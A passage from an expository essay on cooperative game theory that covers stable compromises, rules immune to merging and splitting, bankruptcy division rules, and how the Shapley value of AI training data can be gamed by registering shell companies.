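The list of parties is especially uncertain when they can't meet. Treutlein studies *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that agents in distant parts of the universe might cooperate even though they can never communicate or affect one another's choices. If some of them reason in very similar ways, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. All of them could then gain by giving some weight to one another's goals. Treutlein shows that they must all maximize the same weighted sum of utilities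 to reach a Pareto optimal outcome. Each agent therefore has to work out independently whose utilities to include and how much weight to give them.

Agents don't have to include everyone in a compromise, so Treutlein asks whether a compromise is *coalitionally stable*, meaning that no group could make all its members better off by cooperating only with each other. The stable compromises form the core, defined here without assuming that agents can transfer utility to one another.

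In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents, A, B and C, each get 3 if they pursue only their own goals. A and B can help each other with little sacrifice, and they can also help C a lot, but C can do little for them.

| What the agents do | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pursues its own goals | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B cooperate without C | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| All three adopt the Nash solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |

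The Nash solution is unstable because A and B do better by cooperating without C. If they merged into one party that cared about their total, with a fallback of 3 each if talks failed, the Nash solution would give them even less. They would get 4 each and C would get 7, as in Harsanyi's paradox. But if A and B would keep cooperating after talks with C failed, their fallback would be 5 each, and C could offer them nothing better.

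In that example, the compromise that leaves C with 3 is stable. In another, whether a stable compromise exists depends on what an agent can expect if it stays out. When each agent pursues its own goals, A and B get 5 each and C gets 15, because C benefits from their separate projects. If A and B cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and C falls to 5. A compromise between all three could give them 6, 6 and 17, which is better for everyone than not cooperating. But A and B won't accept less than 8 each, and C won't accept less than 15 if it assumes that A and B would otherwise work separately. No outcome satisfies all three, so the core is empty.

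C's assumption is the weak point, since A and B have every reason to cooperate without C. Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists under two conditions. Each agent's utility must be a sum of separate contributions from all the agents, and a group that breaks away must allow for the outsiders forming their own compromises. The proof allows for the outsiders choosing the compromise that is worst for the group, but excludes threats to punish the group that would also hurt the outsiders.

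Treutlein then suggests using what each agent could guarantee itself under these conditions as the disagreement point. In the second example, this lowers C's fallback from 15 to 5, and the agreement between A and B becomes stable. But this change doesn't guarantee that the Nash solution is stable. In the first example, every agent's fallback is still 3, so the Nash solution is still the one A and B would reject.

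### Whom to include at the factory

Another objection to using these solutions as standards of fairness is that the fair share depends on whom the analyst lists. Suppose a factory produces one unit for each worker but nothing without its owner. With ten workers, the Shapley value gives the owner 5 units and each worker half a unit. The owner might argue that this is fair because the factory can run without any one worker but not without its owner.

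A worker could reply that the factory also needed the people who built it, the researchers who designed its machines and the owner's parents, whose money paid for it. If the analyst adds one builder, one researcher and one parent to the list and treats all three as indispensable, the owner's credit falls from 5 units to 2. But the ten workers' total also falls from 5 units to 2, because a worker now adds something only by arriving after all four indispensable people, which happens in a fifth of all orders. The builder, the researcher and the parent get the other 6 units.

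The owner can answer that a bargain concerns only those who can still withhold something. The builder has finished the job and the parents have handed over the money, so neither can stop production now. That may be a good reason to leave them out of a negotiation, but it doesn't show that they deserve nothing.

It also doesn't settle how many times to count the owner. If the owner puts the building in one company and the machines in another, each company can stop the factory from running. The two companies together then get about 6.67 units instead of 5, and the workers' total falls to about 3.33, although the same person still decides for both companies.

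## Can any rule be immune to both merging and splitting?

A rule that divides a fixed pot in proportion to size gives nobody a reason to merge or split, so one might hope for a rule that does the same in every cooperative game. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that there is none, as long as the rule is anonymous and always pays out exactly what the full group is worth. (Without the second condition, a rule that pays nobody anything would do.)

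### Two mergers that can't both be neutral

The proof uses a game with three agents. Alone, agents 1 and 2 are worth 1 each, and agent 3 is worth 2. Agents 1 and 2 are worth 4 together, either of them is worth 3 with agent 3, and all three are worth 6. Suppose a rule is both merging-proof and splitting-proof, so that a merged agent always gets exactly what its members would get separately.

First, suppose agents 1 and 2 merge. The merged agent is worth 4, agent 3 is worth 2, and the two are worth 6 together. The same two-agent game arises if three identical agents are worth 2 each, 4 in pairs and 6 together, and two of them merge. An anonymous rule gives each identical agent 2, so the merged pair gets 4. Because both mergers produce the same game, agents 1 and 2 also get 4 when merged, and therefore 4 in total when separate. They are interchangeable, so they get 2 each, which leaves 2 for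 agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 therefore get 4 in total.

If agents 2 and 3 merge instead, the merged agent is worth 3, agent 1 is worth 1, and the total is still 6. The same game arises when three of four identical agents merge, if the four are worth 1 each, 2 in pairs, 3 in threes and 6 all together. Each of the four gets 1.5, so the merged agent gets 4.5. Agents 2 and 3 must therefore get 4.5 together when separate, but they get only 4.

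The contradiction requires both kinds of immunity. Under a splitting-proof rule, the agent formed by merging 1 and 2 gets at least 4, and the agent formed by merging 2 and 3 gets at least 4.5, since otherwise they would gain by splitting into identical agents. Because the rule is also merging-proof, agents 1 and 2 together get at least 4 when separate, and agents 2 and 3 together get at least 4.5. By anonymity, agents 1 and 2 get equal amounts, so agent 1 gets at least 2. But agents 2 and 3 get at least 4.5 of the 6, which leaves at most 1.5 for agent 1.

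For any two agents whose worths are positive whole numbers, the comparison with identical agents shows that a rule immune to both merging and splitting would have to divide their total in proportion to what each is worth alone. In the three-agent game, the three pairs would then get 4, 4.5 and 4.5, or 13 in total. But each agent belongs to two pairs, so these amounts should add up to twice 6, or 12.

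Different rules fail at different points in the proof. Under the Shapley value, agents 2 and 3 together get 4 whether or not they merge. But three of the four identical agents together get 4.5 when separate and only 4 when merged, so an agent worth 3 would gain by splitting into three.

### Rules that stay in the core

A rule with only one kind of immunity is easier to find. Equal division is merging-proof, because $t$ of $n$ agents get $t/n$ of the total when separate and $1/(n-t+1)$ when merged, which is never more. Knudsen and Østerdal suggest a splitting-proof rule that gives everything to the agent with the highest worth alone, or divides it equally among those tied. If every agent is worth something alone and separate groups never lose by working together, each piece of an agent is worth less than the whole agent, so splitting can't help.

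Both rules can give a group less than it could get by itself. A designer who wants to prevent groups from leaving needs a rule that always picks a division in the core. This is possible only in *balanced* games, which are those with a nonempty core. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that on balanced games, an anonymous rule that always picks from the core can be neither merging-proof nor splitting-proof.

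Their example of a profitable merger could describe a small glove market. Agent 1 has a left glove, agents 2 and 3 each have a right glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. Agents 1 and 2 can earn the dollar without agent 3, so every division in the core gives agent 3 nothing. Agent 2 gets nothing for the same reason, which leaves the whole dollar to agent 1. If agents 2 and 3 merge, agent 1 has only one possible partner, and an anonymous rule gives each side 50 cents.

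In the splitting example, two agents are worth 2 each alone and 5 together, so each gets 2.5. One of them then splits into three agents. Each piece is worth nothing alone, but any two of them, or all three together, are worth 2. In the core, any two pieces together get at least 2. Adding up the three pairs gives at least 6 and counts each piece twice, so the three pieces together get at least 3. The other original agent gets at least 2, which uses up the whole 5. The agent that split therefore gets 3 instead of 2.5.

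Both examples depend on agents who can replace one another, such as the two owners of right gloves. Such replacement can't occur in a convex game, where agents never add less by joining a larger coalition. Every convex game is balanced, and it remains convex after a merger. The impossibility proof uses only convex games, so restricting a rule to them doesn't make both kinds of immunity possible, but it does allow a core rule to have one of them.

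The *Dutta–Ray solution*, proposed by Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray in 1989, picks the most equal division in the core of a convex game. Platz and Østerdal (2010), in *Forming and Dissolving Partnerships in Cooperative Game Situations*, explain how to calculate it. The calculation starts with the coalition that has the highest worth per member, or the largest such coalition if there is a tie, and gives each member that average. It then repeats this step with the remaining agents, counting only the worth they add to the agents who already have their shares.

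In the three-agent game, the highest average is 2. The full group reaches it, so everyone gets 2. If agents 2 and 3 merge, the merged agent is worth 3 alone and 6 together with agent 1, so the highest average is 3 and each gets 3. Agents 2 and 3 got 4 in total before merging, so they lose 1.

Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no merger in a convex game is profitable under the Dutta–Ray solution. Suppose one were. Moving from the old division to the new one would then involve transferring money from some outsider to the merged agent, and this would make the division more equal. The outsider must therefore have more than the merged agent, and so more than each of its members had. In the original game, giving some of the outsider's money to any member would also have made the division more equal, so the core must have ruled it out. This means that, for each member, some coalition includes the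 outsider but not that member and already gets only its own worth. In a convex game, the agents common to all these coalitions also get only their own worth. They include the outsider but no merging agent, so the same group would prevent the transfer after the merger too.

Knudsen and Østerdal also construct a splitting-proof core rule for *strictly monotonic* convex games, in which adding an agent always raises a coalition's worth. A convex game has this property when every agent is worth something alone. The rule orders agents by how much the full group would lose without them, from the smallest loss to the largest. Agents join in that order, and each gets the worth it adds on joining. If agents tie, the rule averages the payoffs over their possible orders.

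In the three-agent game, agent 3 arrives first and gets 2. Agents 1 and 2 follow in either order. The earlier one gets 1 and the later one gets 3, so each averages 2. If agents 2 and 3 merge, the full group would lose 5 without them, so they arrive after agent 1 and get 5. In general, a merged agent arrives no earlier than its last member did, and arriving later never lowers an agent's payment in a convex game. Merging therefore never hurts, so splitting never helps.

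The four rules agree while the agents are separate, but they treat this merger differently:

| Rule | Agents 2 and 3 when separate | Agents 2 and 3 when merged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 4 | 3 |
| Dutta–Ray solution | 4 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 |
| Splitting-proof core rule | 4 | 5 |

Knudsen and Østerdal conjecture that the Dutta–Ray solution is the only merging-proof core rule on convex games. They also leave open whether a splitting-proof core rule exists for convex games in which some agents are worth nothing alone.

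### Dividing an estate

Both kinds of immunity are possible in a *claims problem*, where people hold claims on an estate that is too small to pay them all. Suppose a bankrupt firm has 90 dollars left and owes 60 to one creditor and 120 to another. Under *equal awards*, everyone gets the same amount, but never more than their claim, so each creditor gets 45. Under *equal losses*, everyone loses the same amount, but never more than their claim. The claims exceed the estate by 90, so each creditor loses 45, and they get 15 and 75.

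Now the larger creditor splits her claim between two names, with 60 under each name. The three claims are equal, so any rule that treats equal claims equally pays 30 on each, or 60 to her in total.

| Rule | Her payment under one name | Her payment under two names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 45 | 60 |
| Proportional division | 60 | 60 |
| Equal losses | 75 | 60 |

Under the equal awards rule, a creditor can gain by splitting her claim. Merging is what helps under equal losses, so two creditors with claims of 60 each would gain by combining them. Only proportional division pays creditors the same total whether they split or merge their claims.

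The *Talmud rule* can reward either splitting or merging, depending on the size of the estate. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, it belongs to a family of rules that lie between equal awards and equal losses. If the estate is exactly half of all the claims, as it is here, the rule pays half of each claim, like proportional division. It divides a smaller estate by equal awards and a larger one by equal losses, capping each award or loss at half the claim. With an estate of 60, the larger creditor gets 30 under one name and 40 under two. With an estate of 120, she gets 90 under one name and 80 under two.

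Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, prove that with at least three potential claimants, proportional division is the only rule that pays out the whole estate, never pays a negative amount, and makes any two claimants indifferent to merging or splitting. The proof needs immunity only for pairs, not for larger groups. It also doesn't need to assume anonymity, because in their model a merged claim can be held in any member's name. If a rule paid more on claims in Ann's name than in Bob's, they could gain by putting both claims in Ann's name.

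Creditors can also manipulate a rule by transferring claims among themselves, without adding or removing anyone. In an example from Ju and colleagues, three creditors claim 1, 3 and 3 from an estate of 6, and equal awards pays them 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers 1 unit of claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone gets 2, so the first two creditors together receive 4 instead of 3.5. Under proportional division, a group's total payment depends only on the sum of its claims, so a transfer within the group doesn't change that total.

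Proportional division can also handle claims of different kinds, such as bonds and stocks, where the firm must repay bondholders before it pays stockholders anything. A rule that pays the bonds first and divides the money for each kind of claim proportionally is still immune to merging and splitting, because a merged creditor's bonds and stocks each add up. Ju and colleagues apply the same mathematics to probability. When someone learns that it rained or snowed yesterday, Bayes' rule scales up the probabilities of rain and snow in proportion. The probability of rain is then the same whether the person lists rain as one possibility or light and heavy rain separately.

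None of this stops people from exaggerating their claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* considers claimants who pay a fixed amount per dollar to prove a true claim and at least as much to support a false one. Under proportional division, an extra dollar of claim can bring in anything from almost nothing to almost a dollar, depending on the other claims. Proportional division therefore guarantees that honesty is the best policy only if proving a true claim is free and each false dollar costs at least a dollar. With two claimants, the Talmud rule pays 50 cents for each extra dollar claimed, up to the size of the estate. It therefore makes honesty the best policy whenever proving a true dollar costs at most 50 cents and supporting a false one costs at least 50 cents.

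### Why claims escape the impossibility

Two claims of 60 always merge into a claim of 120, whoever holds them, but a coalition's worth can differ from the sum of its members' worths. In Knudsen and Østerdal's game, agents 1 and 2 are worth 1 each but 4 together, so dividing the total in proportion to worth favors some mergers over others.

One can turn a claims problem into a game by defining a coalition's worth as whatever would be left of the estate after everyone else had been paid in full. With an estate of 90 and claims of 60 and 120, the smaller creditor is worth 0, the larger is worth 30 and the two are worth 90 together. The worths would be the same if the larger creditor claimed only 90. But proportional division pays that creditor 60 on a claim of 120 and 54 on a claim of 90, so it uses information the worths don't contain.

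*On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules* (2013) presents a theorem by Curiel, Maschler and Tijs that generalizes this point. By this theorem, one can calculate a rule's payments from the worths alone exactly when the rule ignores any part of a claim above the size of the estate. Ignoring that part would restore the incentive to split. If a court capped every claim at 90 before dividing the estate proportionally, the larger creditor would get 54 under one name and 60 under two.

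### Splitting a surplus in proportion to worth

A rule for games can come closer to proportional division by using what each agent is worth alone as a kind of claim. The *proportional Shapley value* divides the surplus from each coalition (its Harsanyi dividend) in proportion to what the members are worth alone, instead of equally:

$$\mathrm{Sh}^p_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{v(\{i\})}{\sum_{j\in S}v(\{j\})}\,\Delta(S).$$

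Suppose two agents are worth 1 and 2 alone and 6 together, so their joint surplus is 3. The larger agent gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 under the ordinary Shapley value and 2 + 2 = 4 under the proportional one. If it splits into two agents worth 1 each, and all three agents are needed to produce the surplus, the two pieces get 4 in total under either rule. The larger agent therefore gains by splitting under the ordinary Shapley value but not under the proportional one.

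*Coalitional substitution of players and the proportional Shapley value* (Besner, 2025) uses a similar idea to characterize the rule. Suppose several newcomers replace one agent's contribution to the surplus of a single coalition, and their stand-alone worths add up to that agent's. The first condition is that everyone else's payment stays the same. The second is that the rule pays out the whole total, and the third is that an agent's payment does not change when someone with whom it creates no surplus leaves. If all stand-alone worths are positive rational numbers, only the proportional Shapley value satisfies all three conditions. *Player splitting, players merging, the Shapley set value and the Harsanyi set value* (Besner, 2018) uses splitting and merging conditions to characterize broader families of rules whose weights can depend on the game.

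The proportional Shapley value is no exception to Knudsen and Østerdal's theorem. In their three-agent game, it gives agents 2 and 3 a total of 4 when separate and 4.5 when merged. The pair is worth 3, the sum of what each agent is worth alone, but only agent 2 creates a surplus with agent 1. After the merger, agent 3's worth also counts toward the pair's share of that surplus. The rule also works only if every agent is worth something alone. It can't divide the ice cream among Charlie, Marcie and Pattie, because none of them can buy any alone and the formula would divide by zero.

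### When the number of agents stays the same

Agents can change a game in their favor without merging or splitting. Platz and Østerdal study *partnerships*, whose members agree to work with outsiders only if all the partners take part. Partners still count as separate agents. For example, if two of three keyholders form a partnership, their total Shapley value remains 2/3, because opening the safe already required both of them. A merger would reduce it to 1/2.

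Platz and Østerdal prove that equal division is the only rule that treats interchangeable agents equally and never rewards a group for forming or dissolving a partnership. The ice cream game shows why. Suppose Marcie and Pattie form a partnership. If this doesn't change their total, it doesn't change Charlie's share either. The girls are now interchangeable, so they split the rest equally. Next, Charlie and Marcie also form a partnership, which leaves Pattie's share unchanged. Now nobody can buy anything unless all three take part, so each must get a third of the 1,000 grams. Pattie therefore already had a third after the first partnership, and so did Marcie. That leaves a third for Charlie, whose share was the same in the original game. The same argument works for each of the girls.

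Equal division pays a full share even to someone who contributes nothing. If a rule pays such people nothing, somebody can gain by bringing them into a partnership. Suppose agents 2 and 3 can earn a dollar together, and agent 1 adds nothing. Agents 2 and 3 get 50 cents each. If agent 2 forms a partnership with agent 1, agent 3 needs both of them to earn the dollar. All three are then interchangeable, so each gets a third, and the partners together get 67 cents instead of 50.

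But the partners gain only as a pair. Agent 2 drops from 50 cents to 33 and would refuse unless agent 1 paid compensation. Platz and Østerdal show that if partners can't make such payments, a rule for convex games can remove both incentives and still pay nothing to agents who contribute nothing. The rule divides the total equally among all agents who contribute something.

Under the Shapley value, no group in a convex game gains in total by dissolving a partnership. But individual agents may still keep changing partners. In one of Platz and Østerdal's games, agent 1 is worth 1 with either of the other two, all three are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth nothing. The Shapley values depend on who is in a partnership:

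| Partnership | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |

Agents 2 and 3 both gain by forming a partnership. Agents 1 and 2 then do better by partnering with each other. Agent 1 would now rather have no partner, and once it leaves, agents 2 and 3 have a reason to partner again.

Basteck and Huettner consider groups that misreport how they produce their joint worth. In their advertising example, the managers of two channels might attribute joint sales to one channel. Suppose a rule distributes the whole total, treats interchangeable agents equally and gives nothing to agents who contribute nothing. Unless there are exactly two agents, the Shapley value is the only such rule under which a group can't gain in total by either of two manipulations. The first is shifting worth among its members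 without changing any outsider's contribution, and the second is lowering the group's own worth while leaving all other worths unchanged.

The condition about outsiders is essential. Suppose Marcie and Pattie could also change what either of them can buy with Charlie, without changing what the two girls can buy together. If they reported 750 grams for each of those purchases instead of 500, every pair would be worth 750, and the three children would be interchangeable. Charlie would get a third of the total. If the report can't change the girls' combined share, Charlie must already have been getting a third. Basteck and Huettner prove that, among rules that pay out the total and treat interchangeable agents equally, only equal division is immune to this broader manipulation.

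### What a designer can give up

A designer who wants both kinds of immunity can give up anonymity. For example, a rule that pays everything to whichever agent includes Ann is immune, because merging with others or splitting off other members doesn't change what her agent gets. A less extreme version gives each person a fixed share and pays a merged agent the sum of its members' shares. But the designer then has to know who belongs to each agent, and other people must not be able to pose as Ann.

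A designer can also keep anonymity and restrict the games. Under the Shapley value, a merger changes the merging agents' total payoff only through surpluses that at least two of them share with an outsider. If every surplus comes from a single agent or a pair, no such surpluses exist, so the Shapley value is immune to both merging and splitting. This restriction might suit a trading network in which each trade benefits exactly two people and doesn't affect the value of other trades. The designer would still have to prevent splits that create surpluses among three agents, as when a trader puts a machine and its only key under different names.

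If neither option is available, the designer can choose which manipulation to allow. For claims, equal losses is a reasonable choice if creditors can easily invent extra names but can't easily combine their claims, while equal awards is better if merging is the greater danger. *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules* shows that equal awards is the only rule that satisfies both a strong form of immunity to merging and a condition called contraction independence, and gives a parallel result for equal losses.

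Finally, the designer can fix the list of agents before anyone merges or splits. An anonymous rule such as the Shapley value can then divide the credit among the agents on the list, and a merged group gets the sum of its members' shares.

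## How does a fixed list of agents remove the incentive?

A designer who fixes the list in advance writes down the basic agents before anyone merges or splits, and refers all credit to them from then on. Call such a list *canonical*. The rule that goes with it first works out the credit $\varphi_i(v)$ of every agent on the list, as if nobody had formed a group. It then pays each group $S$ the sum of its members' credits, which we can write as $C(S)$. If two separate groups $S$ and $T$ merge, they get

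$$C(S\cup T)=\sum_{i\in S\cup T}\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{i\in S}\varphi_i(v)+\sum_{i\in T}\varphi_i(v)=C(S)+C(T).$$

Reading the same line from right to left shows that splitting changes nothing either. Outsiders also keep the same credit, because their credit depends only on the list and the worths, and regrouping changes neither.

If the list consists of Charlie, Marcie and Pattie, the Shapley value credits them with 250, 375 and 375 grams of ice cream. Marcie and Pattie get 750 grams between them whether they turn up at the shop as one customer or two.

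This doesn't contradict Knudsen and Østerdal's impossibility theorem, because the rule is anonymous only toward the agents on the list. The shop has to know who is behind each customer, since a single child with 9 dollars who meets Charlie gets 875 grams, while Marcie and Pattie, as one customer with 9 dollars, get 750.

It also requires knowing what Charlie could buy with Marcie alone, even if the girls now always shop together. This kind of information may be impossible to get for a firm whose departments have never worked apart. It is easier to get for AI training data, because a company can leave out any part of the data, retrain the model and measure the difference.

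### Shell companies

Methods for valuing training data usually define the worth of a set of examples as the performance of a model trained on it. Some calculate a Shapley value for every example. But data usually come in batches from different owners, so others treat each owner as a single agent. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) does this to study how one owner's value changes as more owners join.

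If owners are treated as agents, an owner can divide a dataset among several subsidiaries and collect more in total for the same data. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *shell company attack*.

Suppose Ann and Bob each own two examples of the same kind. The first example anyone adds raises the model's accuracy by 10 points, the next by 6, the third by 4 and the last by 3. If each registers as one agent, they get 11.5 points each, half of the total 23. If Bob instead registers his two examples under separate names, Ann adds 16 points if she arrives first, 10 if she arrives second and 7 if she arrives last. Her average falls to 11, and Bob's total rises to 12.

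Bob gains because his two examples overlap less once Ann's data are included. Without her data, his second example adds 4 points less than his first, but with her data it adds only 1 point less. In Segal's terms, Ann is an outsider who raises the complementarity between the examples from −4 to −1, so Bob gains by keeping them separate.

Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $g(s)$ be the expected gain in performance when a model that already has $s$ examples gets one more, with all the examples drawn at random from the same source. Splitting raises an owner's expected total if, at every size $s$,

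$$g(s)-g(s+1)>g(s+1)-g(s+2).$$

When returns are diminishing, this means that each drop in the gain from another example is smaller than the drop before it. Diminishing returns alone aren't enough, as Bob's case shows if we change the numbers:

| Accuracy gained from each successive example | Bob's credit under one name | Bob's credit under two names |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 4, 3 | 11.5 | 12 |
| 10, 8, 6, 4 | 14 | 14 |
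| 10, 9, 7, 4 | 15 | 14.67 |

Economists who study how people respond to risk call a similar condition *prudence*. Lee and colleagues argue that the condition fits machine learning, where performance tends to level off as more data of the same type come in. That seems plausible for large datasets. But a model that learns almost nothing until it has trained on a certain number of examples would violate the condition at the start of its learning curve. The result is also an average over random data from one source, so it doesn't cover an owner whose data are unlike everyone else's.

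Lee and colleagues simulated two owners with 100 examples each, and split one owner's data among two, three and then four subsidiaries. The other owner got less as the number of subsidiaries grew, although neither owner's data had changed.

### Five axioms

They remedy this by putting the individual examples on the list and crediting each owner with the sum of that owner's examples' Shapley values. They call this sum the *Faithful Group Shapley Value* and derive it from five axioms. Each axiom concerns a rule that credits groups once all the examples are sorted into groups.

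- **Null player:** A group gets nothing if no part of it ever adds anything to any set of other examples.
- **Symmetry:** Two groups of the same size get the same credit if their members can be paired off so that swapping partners never affects performance.
- **Linearity:** If the measure of performance is a weighted sum of two others, each group's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits under those two.
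- **Efficiency:** The groups' credits add up to the worth of all the data.
- **Faithfulness:** A group's credit doesn't depend on how the other examples are grouped.

Lee and colleagues prove that the sum of the members' Shapley values is the only rule that satisfies all five. This may be surprising, because faithfulness seems to protect only the outsiders when a group merges or splits.

The ice cream game shows how the proof works. When all three children register separately, the first four axioms are the same as Shapley's, so Charlie must get 250 grams and each girl 375. If the girls then register together, Charlie still gets 250 by faithfulness, and the girls get the remaining 750 of the 1,000 grams by efficiency. In a larger game, the outsiders might then regroup as well, but faithfulness keeps the girls' credit the same. So if a rule always distributes the whole total and a merger never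 changes what outsiders get, the merging agents can't gain or lose.

The usual null player axiom gives no credit to an agent that never adds anything. This version is weaker, because a group that never adds anything *as a whole* can still get credit if parts of it do. Lee and colleagues want credit to reflect what individual members contribute, but this can have odd results.

Suppose a seller has two files, one full of errors and one that corrects them. A rival's data are worth 1 alone, 0 with the faulty file, and 1 with both files. The seller's files are worth nothing without the rival's data, and the correction has no effect without the faulty file. As a single agent, the seller gets nothing. But if the list contains the two files separately, their Shapley values are −1/6 and 1/3, so the seller gets 1/6 for correcting its own errors. This can't happen if adding data never makes the model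 worse, because if the files together add nothing, then each file also adds nothing.

### Logos and patients

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on royalties for AI-generated images. They further trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 30 images from each of four brands (Google, Sprite, Vodafone and Starbucks). They had it generate 20 logos for each brand and divided the royalties according to how much each brand's images had raised the model's likelihood of producing those logos. One would expect Vodafone to get the largest share for a Vodafone logo.

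Next, Lee and colleagues split Google's and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10. When each group counted as one agent, the two brands' total shares rose substantially, and both got more than Vodafone for the logos generated as Vodafone's. When they added up the values of individual images instead, the shares stayed about the same.

The published shares come from a single run, so they don't show how large the effect would usually be. There is less doubt that the summed shares are stable, because this follows from the arithmetic and only errors in estimating the values could change it.

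A second experiment used medical records from 442 people with diabetes. A model learned from part of the data to predict how the disease would progress over a year, and the experiment tested which groups of patients contributed most to its accuracy. Lee and colleagues divided the patients by sex, age and body mass index in seven ways, which produced between 2 and 18 groups. They then added up the credit of the groups in each age category. When groups counted as agents, young, middle-aged and old patients each received the most credit under at least one of the seven divisions. Under the sum rule, young patients received the most credit under all seven.

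The sum rule takes a lot of computation, since there may be thousands of examples and calculating each worth requires training a model. Lee and colleagues reduce the computation by relying on the fact that large random samples tend to resemble the whole. If an owner has a quarter of the data, about a quarter of a large random sample will usually be hers. They therefore only need to measure how performance changes when one of her examples replaces someone else's in a sample with roughly that mix.

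Under some assumptions about how stable the model is, the method needs a number of training runs that grows only slightly faster than the number of examples, $n$. Estimating each example's value separately and adding up the results would need a number of runs that grows roughly with $n^2$. In artificial games with 64, 128 and 256 agents, where the correct answer was known, the method had a smaller error overall than seven others that used the same number of evaluations.

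Even so, each sample in the logo experiment took nearly 30 hours to compute, which limited each estimate to two samples. Very small samples are also a problem, because a model trained on three examples may not work at all. Lee and colleagues suggest padding such samples with uninformative data, such as real examples with their labels shuffled. For the logos, they started from a model already trained on 23 other brands.

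### The list still decides the shares

Under the sum rule, credit doesn't depend on how people group the agents on the list, but it does depend on which agents are listed. Suppose a project needs everything A and B have. If the list is {A, B}, A gets 1/2. If A's contribution is listed as two required entries, {A1, A2, B}, she gets 2/3 (by the earlier formula for splitting a required agent, with $n=k=2$).

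Under the sum rule, she keeps the 2/3 even if A1 and A2 later merge, so regrouping can't correct the list if it was wrong to give her two entries. Likewise, if she deserved two entries and got only one, she can't get the other 1/6 by registering twice.

The ice cream game has at least three plausible lists of agents: the three children, the children with the girls counted as a single household, or even the 12 dollars. The amount a set of dollars can buy depends only on how many there are, so the dollars are interchangeable and each is credited with a twelfth of the 1,000 grams.

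| Basic agents | Charlie | Marcie | Pattie | The girls together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie and the girls' household | 125 | not listed | not listed | 875 |
| The three children | 250 | 375 | 375 | 750 |
| The 12 dollars | 250 | 333 | 417 | 750 |

Under the list of dollars, Pattie gets more than Marcie because she brought more money. Under the list of children, they get the same because Pattie's extra dollar never allows a group to buy a larger pack. In general, when the units on a list are interchangeable, the sum rule pays in proportion to the number of units. This is the linear rule that divided a fixed pot among six people without rewarding merging or splitting.

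Training data have no obvious smallest unit. Burnat and Davidson point out that a designer could count examples, documents, batches or files. Suppose a model is useless unless it is trained on every page of a one-page poem and a 300-page manual. The poet gets half the credit if the list contains works, but only 1/301 if it contains pages. Neither list is obviously wrong, but the manual's author will argue for pages.

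A fixed list therefore moves the incentive to the time when somebody draws up the list. This is still an improvement, because the argument happens only once and people can't adjust their registrations afterward. The designer can also settle the list before anyone knows which projects it will cover. Having two entries helps when a project needs both, but it can hurt when either one is enough, so people who don't yet know which case they will face have less reason to push for a particular list.

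### Synergy within a group

One objection to the sum rule is that it gives a group no credit beyond its members' shares. If two people achieve more together than they could apart, the team seems to deserve something extra.

The members' shares still include what they can achieve together. Suppose the shop gives Marcie and Pattie an extra 100 grams whenever they shop together, with or without Charlie. The pair is then worth 850 grams, and all three children are worth 1,100. The Shapley value divides the surplus from a coalition only among its members, so the girls get all of the extra 100 grams and Charlie still gets 250. A fixed list removes only the gain from registering as one agent, which would have come out of Charlie's share.

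A fixed list works only if the designer updates the worths when a merger really produces something new. It also doesn't help someone who wants to know how much a group matters as a unit. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, study this problem in explanations of AI models, where the importance of a set of inputs can differ from the sum of the inputs' separate importance. They trace the difference to interactions that involve some but not all of the inputs in the set.

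### Mergers that are real

A fixed list also ignores mergers that turn several decision-makers into one. Suppose one of three keyholders buys another's key, and the seller leaves town. Only two people now have to agree to open the safe, but a list with three entries still gives the buyer 2/3. The other keyholder could reasonably object to getting half as much as the buyer when both have the same power to keep the safe shut.

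The answer depends on what the credit is for. If it rewards contributions, each key contributes the same whoever holds it, so the sale shouldn't change anyone else's credit. If it is meant to reflect what each side could obtain by bargaining, the sale has made the list out of date. The third keyholder may then refuse to turn the key for less than half, and the rule will hold only if someone can enforce it.

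Updating the list would fix this but bring back the old incentive. If the designer revises it every January, people who stand to gain from a merger will merge in December. Two-stage rules, which credit groups first and then their members, can recognize mergers immediately, but they can also let people gain by forming a group.

Listing people instead of companies, as the USDA now does for most LLCs, avoids many of these disputes, since people can't merge. But the list can still grow, as it does when Bob and Sue each bring in a daughter as a partner.

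### Acting together under separate names

Agents can also coordinate while staying on the list as separate entries. Marcie could hand her 4 dollars to Pattie before they reach the shop. As with Haller's proxy agreements, the girls would then get the same 875 grams as if they had merged, even though all three children are still on the list.

They would do even better by forming a partnership, in which each keeps her own money but refuses to shop with Charlie unless the other comes too. The girls would then get about 917 grams together, and Charlie would get about 83.

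A designer can stop both tricks by fixing each group's worth along with the list. The shop would record how much money each child brought that morning and calculate what every group could buy with it, ignoring any later gifts or refusals. Listing the dollars would also stop the girls from gaining by handing over money, because each dollar's credit goes to its original owner, but it wouldn't help against the refusal, which changes what the dollars can buy together.

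Buyers of training data are well placed to fix the worths because, once they have the data, they can train a model on any subset without the owners' cooperation. If the data stay with the owners, buyers may have to rely on what the owners report. Burnat and Davidson cite work on participants who exaggerate the value of their data without using false names, and this can benefit them under both the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

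Even a buyer who has all the data must choose how to measure performance. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) finds that most individuals' Shapley payouts depend heavily on which measure the buyer chooses. Contributors who can't influence the list may try to influence the measure instead.

### Copies

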